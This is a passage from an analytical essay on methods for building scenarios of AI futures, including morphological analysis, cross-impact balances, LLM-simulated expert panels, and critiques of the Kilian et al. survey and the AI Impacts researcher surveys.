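This is also the size that Kilian and colleagues report for their survey-based model of AI futures. To count the pairs, note that the four larger dimensions can be combined two at a time in 6 ways, the ten smaller ones in 45 ways, and a larger with a smaller one in 40 ways:

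(6 × 16) + (40 × 12) + (45 × 9) = 981

A group that spent one minute on each pair could judge all the pairs in a little over 16 hours. Judging every configuration at the same rate would take almost 29 years without a break. Another dimension with three conditions would triple the number of configurations to 45 million but add only 138 pairs.

The remaining configurations may still be too many to read. According to Ritchey, 1 to 10 percent usually remain, and even 1 percent of 15 million is about 150,000. Models of the distant future often keep a larger share because people can rule out little about it with confidence.

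Analysts use software to explore large models, fixing one or more conditions to see what remains possible for the others. In the small model, fixing "decentralised" leaves only slow progress but allows any arrival period. Fixing "fast" leaves one or a few developers and arrival within 40 years.

### Cross-impact balances

Two conditions can be compatible even though one makes the other much less likely. Cross-impact balance analysis, a stricter method related to GMA, accounts for such influences. Its inventor, Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart, calls the dimensions "descriptors". *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2023) teaches the method with an imaginary country whose six dimensions allow 486 scenarios.

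Experts score how strongly each condition promotes or hinders every condition in the other dimensions, commonly on a scale from −3 to +3. Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* notes that analysts can also take these scores from the literature or estimate them themselves. Each pair of conditions needs two scores, one in each direction, because fast progress may affect the chance of a treaty differently from how a treaty affects progress.

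The matrix below is an invented example with three dimensions: speed, diffusion and international control. Each row shows how one condition influences the conditions in the columns.

| | Slow | Fast | Concentrated | Decentralised | Treaty | No treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | – | – | −2 | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| **Fast** | – | – | +2 | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| **Concentrated** | 0 | 0 | – | – | +1 | −1 |
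| **Decentralised** | 0 | 0 | – | – | −1 | +1 |
| **Treaty** | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| **No treaty** | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

The scores are based on a simple story in which slow progress gives other developers time to catch up and governments time to negotiate. In this story, a treaty is easier to reach when few developers are involved, and a treaty slows progress.

To test a scenario, the analyst calculates a balance for every condition by adding up the scores it receives from the conditions chosen in the other dimensions:

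Balance of a condition = Σ scores from the chosen conditions in all other dimensions

A scenario is self-consistent if, in each dimension, no alternative has a higher balance than the chosen condition. For example, the scenario that combines slow progress, decentralised AI and a treaty is self-consistent. "Slow" receives 0 from "decentralised" and +2 from "treaty", so its balance is 2, compared with −2 for "fast". "Decentralised" receives +2 from "slow" and 0 from "treaty", so its balance is also 2, compared with −2 for "concentrated". "Treaty" receives +2 from "slow" and −1 from "decentralised", so its balance is 1, compared with −1 for "no treaty".

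Without the treaty, the scenario fails. "Slow" then has a balance of −2 and "fast" has +2, so the other conditions favour fast progress. Of the eight possible scenarios, only two are self-consistent: the original one with the treaty, and fast progress with concentrated AI and no treaty. A cross-consistency assessment would keep all eight unless the group thought some pair of conditions was impossible.

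This strictness depends on scores that nobody can measure. If slow progress were scored as having no influence on the chance of a treaty, "treaty" would have a balance of −1 in the first scenario, and only the second scenario would remain. The method also assumes that influences have time to take full effect, but a real situation can stay unbalanced for years, for example while governments are still negotiating. Weimer-Jehle himself lists as a limit of the method that it studies people's mental models of reality, not reality itself.

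*Systematically linking qualitative elements of scenarios across levels, scales, and sectors* reports that the usual form of the method can become computationally infeasible for models with more than a few dozen scenario elements.

### Where knowledge is thin

A morphological model lets people contribute without claiming to know the whole subject. The 14 dimensions in the large example form 91 pairs, and the organiser can give each pair to people who know both dimensions. Computer scientists can judge whether a type of AI system is compatible with a certain speed of progress, and lawyers can judge whether a form of regulation is compatible with a treaty. The difficult pairs cross disciplines, such as a technical breakthrough and a country's political response. Someone still has to judge these, and perhaps nobody is well qualified to.

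The method also shows exactly where experts disagree. If half of the group thinks that fast progress could lead to decentralised AI, perhaps because developers publish their models for anyone to download, the organiser can run the small model with that pair allowed and with it ruled out. Allowing the pair brings back two configurations, one with fast and decentralised AI within 20 years and one with it in 20 to 40 years. The group can then judge whether the disagreement matters for the decision at hand. When experts dispute cross-impact scores, Weimer-Jehle's options include adding their matrices together, holding a Delphi process and evaluating the matrices as an ensemble.

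*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) observes that official exercises in gathering expert opinion tend to avoid areas of high uncertainty or disagreement, and that their results depend on who takes part. A group that has to judge every pair in a morphological model cannot easily skip the controversial ones, but it may still lack someone who would have objected to its judgments.

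The software lists every surviving configuration, so unfamiliar ones appear beside the obvious ones. In one configuration of the small model, progress is slow but a single developer reaches human-level AI within 20 years. A group might never have thought of this combination, because public debate tends to link early arrival with fast progress. In Norway, the list included crimes by businesses for economic gain. Johansen considers these somewhat relevant to the military, because only the armed forces may be able to reach an offender in a remote area.

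### What the model cannot provide

Neither GMA nor cross-impact balances gives the probability of a scenario. Nine of the 13 configurations in the small model have slow progress, but that does not make slow progress 69 percent likely. The proportion depends on how the group divides up the possible rates of progress, and it would change if the group split "fast" into "fast" and "very fast". A decision-maker who needs to know how much to spend on preparing for each scenario has to get probabilities from another source.

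Nothing in the procedure tests whether the group chose the right dimensions. Johansen says that there are infinitely many ways to split up a problem, and that nobody can be certain the model covers every scenario. The small AI model has no dimension for accidents or public opposition, so it cannot show a future in which a disaster leads governments to stop development. It is also unclear whether the arrival period "over 40 years" includes "never". If it does, the group needs to add "not relevant" to the other dimensions, since AI that never arrives cannot spread.

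Judging pairs can also miss a conflict that involves three conditions. Suppose a model contains these:

- The best AI systems cost more to develop than any company can afford.
- Governments do not pay for AI development.
- Progress is fast.

High costs and a lack of government money can occur together, in which case progress stalls. High costs and fast progress are compatible if governments pay, and fast progress is possible without government money if costs are lower. All three conditions together are hardly possible, but a cross-consistency assessment doesn't exclude them because it checks only pairs, and each pair is consistent. Excluding one of the pairs would also delete legitimate scenarios. The group can instead delete the three-way combination by hand, or merge two of the dimensions into one that describes both costs and who pays them. Cross-impact balances do somewhat better because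 they add up influences from several conditions, but simple addition cannot represent an influence that exists only when two other conditions occur together.

### Whether it improves thinking or decisions

There is little evidence that building a morphological model widens people's thinking or leads to better decisions. Ritchey and Johansen support the method with examples from their own work, which show that groups can complete the process and find the results useful. Neither compares these groups with others that spent the same time on another method. Johansen acknowledges that a full analysis takes a lot of time and that its usefulness is uncertain at the start.

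Researchers could test general morphological analysis (GMA) directly by randomly assigning similar groups to build scenarios either with GMA or by ordinary discussion. Independent judges could then count how many different kinds of future each group had considered. To find out whether GMA improved decisions, the researchers would have to give both groups the same planning problem and compare how well their plans worked in situations neither group had seen.

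Checking old models is cheaper but gives weaker evidence. When a group keeps a configuration, it claims only that the configuration is possible, so almost no event can prove it wrong. Ruling one out is a much stronger claim. The group in the small example ruled out fast progress leading to decentralised AI, so it will have made a clear mistake if that happens. Researchers could count how often something happened that a group had ruled out. A group that excluded very little would do well on this count without having learned anything, so researchers would also need to consider how many configurations it had kept.

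### A language model in place of the panel

The number of judgements needed is a practical obstacle, especially for cross-impact balances. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, propose using a language model to make them. Their paper, which has not been peer-reviewed, applies the idea to Germany's energy transition up to 2050. They simulated all the experts with Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. One author works at Google and the other at a German research centre.

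The model simulated five specialists, in policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. Its instructions were that the specialists should argue, challenge each other and not agree too quickly, but reach one answer on each item. They settled on 15 dimensions with three conditions each, such as low, medium and high public acceptance, which gives about 14.3 million configurations and 1,890 directed scores. Each score came with a confidence rating from 1 to 5.

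Ross and Ross then ran 10,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2050. They varied the scores at random, more widely where the simulated experts had expressed less confidence, and added random shocks to see which scenarios were robust. Ten simulated stakeholders, representing interests such as industry, consumers and labour unions, chose one of four candidate pathways. Three more simulated experts turned that pathway into figures for energy models, including a carbon price.

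The selected pathway reaches net-zero emissions partly because the stakeholders had instructions to prefer pathways that reach net zero by 2050 unless they could justify an exception. The switch to strict climate policy in 2045, which raises the carbon price in this pathway, came from a random draw. Ross and Ross acknowledge this and present the pathway as one possible result. The share of simulations that reach net zero is not an estimate of the probability of doing so, because every simulation starts from the same model's judgements.

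Ross and Ross keep full transcripts of more than 250,000 words and call this a "Glass Box" standard of validation. Anyone can trace a score back to the argument for it, which most workshops don't offer, but the argument may still be wrong. The random variations show how much small errors in the scores affect the results, not whether the scores were reasonable. Ross and Ross report no comparison with a human panel or with later events.

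Five experts played by one model are also less independent than five people, because they share the same training data, and a mistake in it may appear in everything they say, however much they argue. Ross and Ross mention that different models could play the different experts, which might help if the models had different weaknesses. A model that scores well as a forecaster may still not be good at judging how strongly public acceptance affects the building of power lines.

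Researchers could test the proposal by having human specialists score the influences between the same 15 dimensions without seeing the model's answers. If the two matrices led to much the same scenarios, the simulated panel would at least be a cheap substitute for a human one, though both could be wrong about Germany. Running the model several times with the same instructions would show how much its scores vary by chance. For now, the safest use is the hybrid version that Ross and Ross also describe, in which human experts review the model's judgements and overrule them where necessary.

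## Filling a morphological model from a survey: the 2022 study of AI futures

A survey can also supply the judgements for a morphological model. Kilian and colleagues tried this in a study of AI futures, posted as a preprint in November 2022 and published in Futures in August 2023. Kyle Kilian, who started the project as a graduate student, noted in a forum comment at the time that GMA does not usually rely on elicitation, and said the questions had been a challenge.

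### The model, the respondents and the scores

Kilian and colleagues split the future of AI into 14 dimensions, each with three or four conditions.

| Group | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Technological change | Capability, speed of transition, diffusion, accelerants, paradigm, arrival date |
| Society and risk | Race dynamics, dominant type of risk, technical safety risk |
| Control | Safety techniques, developer, developer's region, international governance, company safety governance |

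The researchers looked for respondents to their anonymous survey in three ways. They listed university programmes on AI risk, safety teams at AI companies and organisations that study threats to human survival. They approached published researchers, professors with knowledge of machine learning, and risk analysts. They also advertised on AI safety forums and at conferences such as Stanford's 2022 conference on existential risk. One advertisement, *AI Alternative Futures* (2022), appeared on the forum LessWrong on 27 April.

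Respondents rated the likelihood of each condition separately. A worksheet version of the survey, also called *AI Alternative Futures*, used a five-step scale adapted from the American research organisation MITRE. The steps were "highly unlikely" (0 to 10 percent), "somewhat unlikely" (11 to 40), "even chance" (41 to 60), "somewhat likely" (61 to 90) and "highly likely" (91 to 100).

The impact options ran from "greatly increase" to "greatly decrease". The worksheet's instructions described impact as an effect on security, but also told people to rank conditions from most to least dangerous. Someone who feared a fast transition could therefore have chosen "greatly decrease", meaning security, or "greatly increase", meaning danger.

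The survey produced 79 responses on likelihood but only 42 on impact. Kilian and colleagues think many experts were uncomfortable with the speculation and value judgements that the impact questions required. Kilian wrote in a forum comment that he was also offering a short version that asked only about likelihood, which may be a simpler reason for part of the gap. A condition's likelihood and impact scores therefore come from groups that differ in size and perhaps in makeup.

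These are the average scores for the three dimensions that the preprint discusses most, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Dimension | Condition | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Within 20 years | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| | 20 to 40 years | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| | Over 40 years | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Diffusion | Centralised: one laboratory or government programme | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| | Multipolar: leading companies in several countries | 0.66 | 0.56 |
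| | Decentralised: widely available | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Transition | Slow | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| | Moderate and uncontrolled | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| | Moderate and competitive | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| | Fast | 0.45 | 0.88 |

In a fast transition, an AI system at about human level improves itself to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. Respondents thought this would have the largest impact of any condition in the table, but rated it less likely than either moderate transition. They also worried about AI systems that seek power or influence, which they rated 0.65 for likelihood and 0.84 for impact.

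### Likelihood ratings are not probabilities

AI can arrive in only one of the three periods, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. The scores add up to 1.51:

0.42 + 0.66 + 0.43 = 1.51

The scores for diffusion add up to 1.53 and those for transition to 1.88. We would expect totals above 1 if people rated each condition separately, because they wouldn't have to lower one rating when they raised another. The scores can still show which conditions respondents found more plausible, but a caption in the preprint wrongly describes the score for 20 to 40 years as "almost 70 percent probability". Dividing the score for each period by their total of 1.51 would give 28, 44 and 28 percent, so even the highest-rated period would have less than an even chance. These percentages would still be a guess at how respondents would have divided 100 percent among the periods.

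An average can also hide disagreement. If each answer counts as the midpoint of its band, a score of 0.66 could mean that 58 percent of respondents answered "highly likely" and 42 percent answered "somewhat unlikely", or that nearly everyone was close to "somewhat likely". An organiser would treat these two cases very differently.

The study's time periods are unclear. The preprint's results use 20 to 40 years and over 40 years, whereas its appendix uses 20 to 50 and over 50. The appendix also defines the last period as arrival before 2040, the same as the first. This is presumably a copying error, but any respondent who relied on that definition would have rated the wrong period.

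### Scoring pairs by averaging

Kilian and colleagues next combined the conditions in pairs and gave each pair the average of its two scores. In their example, AI that matches humans in all domains has a likelihood of 0.51 and a moderate, competitive transition has 0.55, so the pair gets 0.53. If these were probabilities, the chance of both could not exceed the smaller one, 0.51. If the two were independent, the chance would be

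0.51 × 0.55 = 0.28

The average is nearly double this. The larger problem is that a pair's score depends only on the two separate scores, so it doesn't show whether the conditions fit together. A fast transition and arrival after more than 40 years average 0.44, slightly higher than the 0.435 for a fast transition and arrival within 20 years, although the preprint reports a strong negative correlation between the first pair's two conditions.

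A cross-consistency assessment is supposed to supply the missing judgement of whether conditions from different dimensions can occur together. The preprint describes this step, but its example of an inconsistent pair is a condition paired with itself, and it gives no example of two conditions from different dimensions that anyone judged incompatible.

The preprint reports 1,120 pairs of conditions after the removal of redundant and inconsistent ones, but this number suggests that none were removed. Even 47 conditions, the highest count in the preprint, can form only 1,081 pairs, including impossible ones such as early and late arrival. The preprint usually mentions 47 conditions and in one place 42, while the dimension sizes it uses to calculate the number of configurations add up to 46.

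The appendix offers a likely explanation. It defines a fifteenth dimension, on unusual routes to superintelligence, such as the internet developing an intelligence of its own. This brings the total to 49 conditions, with four dimensions of four conditions and eleven of three. Leaving out pairs within the same dimension, the number is

(49 × 48 / 2) − (4 × 6 + 11 × 3) = 1,176 − 57 = 1,119

This is one short of the reported figure. The preprint's network results also include conditions labelled "ASI 2" and "ASI 3" (for artificial superintelligence), which match nothing in the 14 dimensions but would fit the fifteenth. The analysis therefore seems to have used all 49 conditions and kept every pair of conditions from different dimensions. If so, the model excluded no futures and had about 45 million configurations rather than the 15 million the preprint reports, though the analysis scored only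 pairs.

### Correlations near 0.99

Kilian and colleagues also calculated correlations to find out which parts of the model depend on each other. Some correlations are almost perfect, such as 0.994 between the two risk dimensions and 0.993 between arrival date and developer. Individual people's answers to different survey questions hardly ever correlate so closely.

Part of the explanation may be that each dimension's score was the average of the scores for all its conditions. For arrival, this combines the ratings for early, middle and late, so a high average doesn't show when a person expects AI. If respondents had given true probabilities for three periods that cover every possibility, everyone's average would be exactly one third and there would be nothing to correlate. The likelihood averages can differ only because some people give higher ratings than others, and people who do so for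 arrival dates probably do so for developers too.

Another possible cause is a small number of data points. Kilian and colleagues averaged the responses in bins of ten for a scatterplot, but they do not say whether they used the same bins for the correlations. If they did, the 79 likelihood responses would make about eight points and the 42 impact responses only four full bins. With four points, two unrelated and normally distributed measures are equally likely to have any correlation between −1 and 1, so about one comparison in ten would give a correlation above 0.9 or below −0.9. This could also account for the strong negative results, such as −0.9 between accelerants and international governance, which rating habits alone would not explain. Recalculating the correlations from the individual responses would show whether binning caused these results.

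The correlations between separate conditions are easier to interpret. An algorithm that looks for groups of tightly linked conditions found two. One contained arrival within 20 years, a fast transition, centralised diffusion, an arms race and weak governance. The other contained arrival after 40 years, decentralised or multipolar diffusion, cooperation and stronger governance. If these links come from individual answers, the respondents may fall into two schools of thought, which would be useful to know when choosing a panel.

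Kilian and colleagues suggest, based on the correlations between opinions, that a change in one condition could influence another. But people who expect an arms race may also expect weak governance because they are pessimists, or because they have read the same books. The correlations show only which beliefs go together, and the survey did not include a question about whether an arms race would weaken governance.

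### From clusters to four scenarios

Kilian and colleagues used k-means clustering to turn the pairs into scenarios. They plotted each pair as a point, according to its average likelihood and impact, and set the number of clusters to four. The algorithm starts with four centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

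Pairs with similar scores therefore end up near each other even if they contradict each other. For example, slow transition with arrival within 20 years scores 0.38 for likelihood and 0.49 for impact, while centralised diffusion with arrival after 40 years scores 0.41 and 0.55. No single future could contain both pairs, because their arrival times conflict.

Kilian and colleagues then assigned each condition to the group where it scored highest and wrote a story for each group.

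| Scenario | Arrival | What happens | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | After about 2062 | Countries turn inward, large AI companies lose their lead, and networks of scientists look for a new approach. Cyberattacks are the main danger. | Low impact, moderate likelihood |
| Accelerating Change | About 2042 to 2062 | A few Western technology companies become more powerful than states, and institutions cannot keep up. | One of the more plausible futures |
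| Shadow Intelligent Networks | About 2042 to 2062 | General intelligence emerges from many limited AI systems that communicate with each other and are hard to control. | Low impact, moderate likelihood |
| Emergence | Before 2042 | A non-Western state or company achieves a fast transition during an arms race, with a risk that the system seeks power. | Very high impact, somewhat unlikely |

The stories are varied and readable, and the third is less familiar than the others. But their coherence comes from the authors, because the clustering sorted pairs only by score. The preprint's claim that the four "span the universe of plausible futures" is also too strong, because a different number of clusters would have produced a different set, and the four leave out most combinations of the 14 dimensions.

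The likelihoods of the scenarios have no direct basis in the survey either. According to the preprint, participants ranked Shadow Intelligent Networks between somewhat and very likely, but they had rated only single conditions, and the scenario did not exist yet. A complete scenario is much less likely than its parts. If 14 independent conditions each had a probability of 0.7, the chance of all of them together would be

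0.7¹⁴ = 0.007

or less than one percent. Conditions that tend to occur together would raise this figure, but never above the probability of the least likely one.

### What "exploration, not prediction" excuses

Kilian and colleagues have a reply to much of this. They told respondents in the worksheet that the ratings were only meant to create a continuum of risk and likelihood, "not prediction". *Request for Assistance*, another appeal for respondents, likewise described the aim as outlining the space of plausible futures. The preprint calls forecasting specific paths untenable.

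This defence is fair for several uses. The 14 dimensions are a helpful checklist for someone writing scenarios about AI, whatever the scores. Ratings that add up to 1.51 do no harm if they only help a writer notice conditions that people consider unlikely but serious, such as a fast transition. Stories without probabilities can also be useful for testing a plan. A ministry could ask how its AI policy would work in each of the four futures without believing that any of them will happen.

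The defence does not cover claims about trends, the likelihood of a scenario, or the influence of one development on another. The preprint's abstract reports "increased uncertainty" about a single powerful AI agent and "increased concern" about failures of alignment, meaning AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, but one survey cannot show an increase. Earlier surveys used different questions and respondents, so the low score for a fast transition may reflect a change of opinion, the wording, or the choice of respondents.

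An exploratory study should also separate possible futures from impossible ones and find futures that nobody had considered. A morphological model that excludes no combination of conditions does not separate them, and four stories built around the scores of single conditions are a weak way to find new ones.

### How broad the net was

Kilian and colleagues recruited widely, including among company staff, academics and forum readers, but they looked mostly in communities interested in the dangers of AI. They did not specifically target economists, labour researchers or specialists in international law, although the model has dimensions on monopolies, arms races and treaties. They also acknowledge a strong Western bias, which matters for questions such as whether Asia or the West will develop advanced AI first.

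Kilian and colleagues do not report how many people they invited, and their forum appeals would have made this hard to count. Saeri and colleagues did better in their 2026 Delphi study. They tracked 826 of their invitations, which produced 163 completed surveys, and screened everyone at entry for relevant work experience or publications. Their participants also rated only the risks they knew about. Kilian and colleagues instead averaged ratings from a general pool of respondents, so a machine-learning engineer's view of treaties could count as much as a diplomat's.

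Kilian and colleagues say that the survey's last two questions were meant to separate experts from enthusiasts, and in the worksheet they asked respondents how familiar they were with long-term risk, AI safety, AI governance and existential risk. But the preprint gives only pooled averages, so readers can't tell whether experts and enthusiasts, or company staff and academics, gave different answers. Comparing these groups could have tested the case for a wide survey. If they agreed, a smaller and better qualified sample would have been enough, but if they differed, the pooled score depends on how many of each happened to reply.

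With 79 people, only large differences between groups would have been visible. If individual ratings typically vary by about 0.25 around the average, two groups of 40 would have to differ by roughly 0.11 before chance became an unlikely explanation. A gap as large as the one between centralised and multipolar diffusion would still be detectable.

In forum comments, Kilian acknowledged that the survey was "rather ambiguous", mentioned the pressure of a six-month project and suggested another round with a workshop. *Scenario Mapping*, a further version of the questionnaire, included plans for a second iteration with domain experts, but the preprint reports only the survey.

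Such a round could have made better use of the wide survey. The 14 dimensions produce 981 pairs to judge. Having three people judge each pair would take 2,943 judgements, or about 37 for each of the 79 respondents. The organisers could have given people pairs from fields they knew, collected a reason for each exclusion, and used a workshop only for the pairs on which the three disagreed. The likelihood ratings would then have been useful for choosing which of the surviving configurations to write about.

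### A later project with fewer dimensions

Between August 2024 and April 2025, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote AI scenarios by combining morphological analysis with expert review. Its staff began with 25 factors and reduced them to nine, keeping those that mattered for policy decisions and were as independent of each other as possible. They dropped public backlash because it works mainly through other factors, such as the chance of a treaty, and job losses because these follow largely from what AI can do.

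Each of the nine is a yes-or-no question with a fairly exact definition. AI research counts as automated, for example, if AI agents can speed up the whole process at least threefold. A safety agreement counts if at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, adopt binding limits on AI development. Together, the questions have 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers, few enough for a small team to handle.

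The staff looked for pairs and triplets of answers to exclude, and published their reasons. They ruled out an escalating arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, arguing that governments would not treat AI as a security priority until it could speed up its own development. They also ruled out one combination of three answers, which a check of pairs alone would have missed. The four exclusions CFG describes leave 210 of the 512 combinations. A reader who thinks an arms race could start earlier can restore 42 of the excluded combinations by allowing that pair.

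As well as impossible combinations, CFG's staff excluded some possible ones. They left out futures in which powerful AI models are freely available and no large-scale misuse follows. They did this because they considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to limit the number of scenarios, and they said it was not because such futures are unlikely. A government deciding whether to restrict freely available models would therefore see the cases that favour restriction and none that count against it. The code that CFG prints beside this exclusion seems to describe the opposite case, in which the guardrails against misuse are insufficient.

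The team sorted what remained into about ten storylines and sent drafts to 20 experts from academia, civil society and government. It excluded people with direct industry ties to keep the group independent of commercial interests. The process only slightly resembles Delphi, which CFG says inspired it. The experts commented on drafts and debated them online, but CFG describes no anonymous rounds of estimates. The first draft of the arms race scenario ended in acute conflict, and the team added a second ending after some experts argued that a long, tense stand-off was also plausible.

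CFG chose not to assign likelihoods to the scenarios, which avoided the arithmetic problems of the 2022 study but left readers without guidance on which futures to prepare for most. The experts saw the scenarios only after the staff had chosen the nine factors and made the exclusions. Many of the experts came from organisations that forecast AI or study its risks, such as the AI Futures Project, Epoch AI and Convergence Analysis. CFG's group was smaller and more carefully selected than that of Kilian and colleagues, but it came largely from the same community.

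## Running a wide survey

Kilian and colleagues had 79 respondents, whereas AI Impacts received 2,778 responses to its 2023 survey of AI researchers. A sample that large can show quite precisely what researchers think, but it adds much less to our knowledge of the future because people in the same field tend to make the same mistakes.

### How many independent judgements a sample contains

Suppose that n people estimate the same quantity and that their errors are about equally large. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the average keeps improving as more people answer. But if any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the average is only as accurate as that of a smaller number of independent people:

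Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

To see why, let σ² be the variance of one person's error. The error of the average then has a variance of σ² × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n. With m independent people, it would be σ² / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula.

| Correlation of errors | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
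| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.3, ten people count as 2.7 independent judgements and a thousand count as 3.3. The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so adding another thousand people would barely change it. Nobody knows the correlation for long-range AI forecasts, because the errors can't be calculated before the outcome, but it is unlikely to be near zero among people in one field.

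Breadth of background helps more than headcount. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.3 within a field but only 0.1 between fields. Two people from each of five fields then count as

10 / (1 + 0.3 + 8 × 0.1) = 4.8

independent judgements, more than a thousand people from one field. This assumes that all ten know equally much about the question. An economist who knows little about AI will make different errors from a computer scientist, but probably larger ones too.

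The number of respondents matters when the aim is to describe opinion. If half of a random sample holds a view, the 95 percent margin of error is about 18 percentage points with 30 people, 4 points with 600 and 2 points with 2,778. A large sample can therefore reveal differences between subgroups that a panel of ten could not. In the 2023 survey, 624 respondents with a first degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years earlier than the 985 with a first degree from elsewhere. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a similar difference between Asian and North American respondents in the 2016 survey.

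Even a big survey can leave too few people in each group when the analyst divides it finely. Grace and colleagues found that respondents' time in the field had no significant effect on when they expected high-level machine intelligence. But the four groups they compared had only 36 to 65 people each, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### How AI Impacts runs its surveys

For the 2023 edition, AI Impacts tried to reach everyone who had published in the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. The organisers collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. They received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15 percent.

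To get that many responses, the organisers first offered 50 dollars to one small pilot group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone. They announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. They described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people could not easily decide whether to take part based on their opinions about risk. They had also tested the questions by asking researchers to explain aloud how they understood them.

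To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gives most questions to only 5 to 50 percent of respondents, according to its *FAQ*. In 2023, for example, it received 1,714 usable answers on HLMI, 774 on the automation of all occupations, and roughly 250 on each of 39 individual tasks. Questions are assigned at random, so each group is a fair sample of all the respondents. Random assignment also lets AI Impacts test how wording affects answers, since the groups that see different versions should otherwise be alike.

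A wide survey has no interviewer to correct misunderstandings. Respondents gave three year-probability pairs for each development, and 206 of 2,752 people gave at least one set in which the probability was lower for a later year. This is impossible, because a development that is feasible by 2033 is also feasible by 2043. The organisers removed these answers, fitted a curve to each person's remaining answers, and averaged the curves. AI Impacts (2024) has published a separate report by Tom Adamczewski on how to analyse such forecasts.

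| Answers collected | Respondents | Even chance that machines can do all tasks | Even chance that machines can do all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The figures for the last row come from Portfolio, which gives 2059 instead of 2060 for HLMI in the 2022 edition. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the notice for the latest edition, describes that edition as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the 2023 edition had more respondents. The results came out in September 2026, 21 months after people answered, so they reflect opinion before the advances of 2025 and 2026.

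The latest edition also shows that a list taken from publications can include many people outside the intended group. The organisers had invited 472 of the 2,052 respondents (23 percent) by mistake. The published response rate of 10 percent counts both the mistaken invitations and the answers to them, so the rate among the intended researchers is uncertain.

### Changes from one edition to the next

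Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. In 2022 the organisers invited only a random half of the authors at two conferences, and in 2023 they added more venues. This wider frame probably did not cause the change, because in 2023 authors at the two original conferences and authors who had published only at the new venues gave dates about three months apart.

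Forecasts for individual tasks changed less than the HLMI forecast. The expected dates for the 32 tasks that appeared in both years moved earlier by an average of one year, and 11 of them moved later. Fifteen of the 18 tasks from the 2016 survey had later dates in 2023 than in 2016. A reader who saw only the HLMI result would overestimate how much researchers had changed their minds about AI in general.

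Most respondents differ from one edition to the next, so comparing editions cannot show which individuals changed their minds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2019 survey by a team that included two of the 2016 survey's authors. The team contacted some of the 2016 respondents again and also invited new ones. Asking the same people again removes differences between samples, although those who agree to a second survey may not be typical of those who took the first.

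### How wording changes the date

Half of the respondents in 2023 received fixed probabilities and had to say in how many years the chance of HLMI would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half received fixed years and had to give the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The group given fixed years put a 50 percent chance of HLMI twice as far away as the group given fixed probabilities. Fixed years also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Each respondent kept the same format throughout, so the format affected all of a person's dates.

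Changing "all tasks" to "all occupations" had an even larger effect. The next table shows how far away respondents in 2023 expected human-level performance to be, for several versions of the question.

| What respondents were asked about | Years until an even chance |
|---|---|
| All tasks, with fixed probabilities | 17 |
| All tasks, with fixed years | 34 |
| All tasks, both formats combined | 24 |
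| All occupations, both formats combined | 93 |

The organisers also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their research area had covered since they started working in it. Extending that progress at the same rate gave a median of 19 years to reach that level, close to the combined answer for all tasks.

Grace and colleagues cannot explain the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only people who forecast HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who forecast when all occupations would be automated had first considered four jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and named one that they thought would be among the last to be automated.

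The second difference may matter more, because it directs respondents' attention to the hardest cases. In the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the median forecast was 25 years until AI could do 90 percent of human tasks and 50 years until it could do 99 percent. If the last few tasks take as long as all the others, someone who has just thought about surgeons will give a later date than someone who has thought about tasks in general. AI Impacts could test this by first asking about the last tasks to be automated and then about HLMI.

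Neither version is the correct one, so a planner should not use either date alone. Wording matters less for comparisons over time, because AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical. It also matters less when the same people compare two tasks in the same format, for example to say which one AI will do first.

How a question is asked can also change what people seem to worry about. In 2024, respondents gave a median chance of 10 percent that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. But Portfolio also mentions an open-question survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. The samples and methods differ, and the two results are compatible, since someone can think there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and still worry more about deepfakes, which already exist.

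### The people who did not answer

A low response rate does no harm if the people who answer think like the people who do not. Suppose they differ, and 50 percent of respondents but only 30 percent of the others hold a certain view. With a response rate of 15 percent, the true share is

0.15 × 50 + 0.85 × 30 = 33 percent

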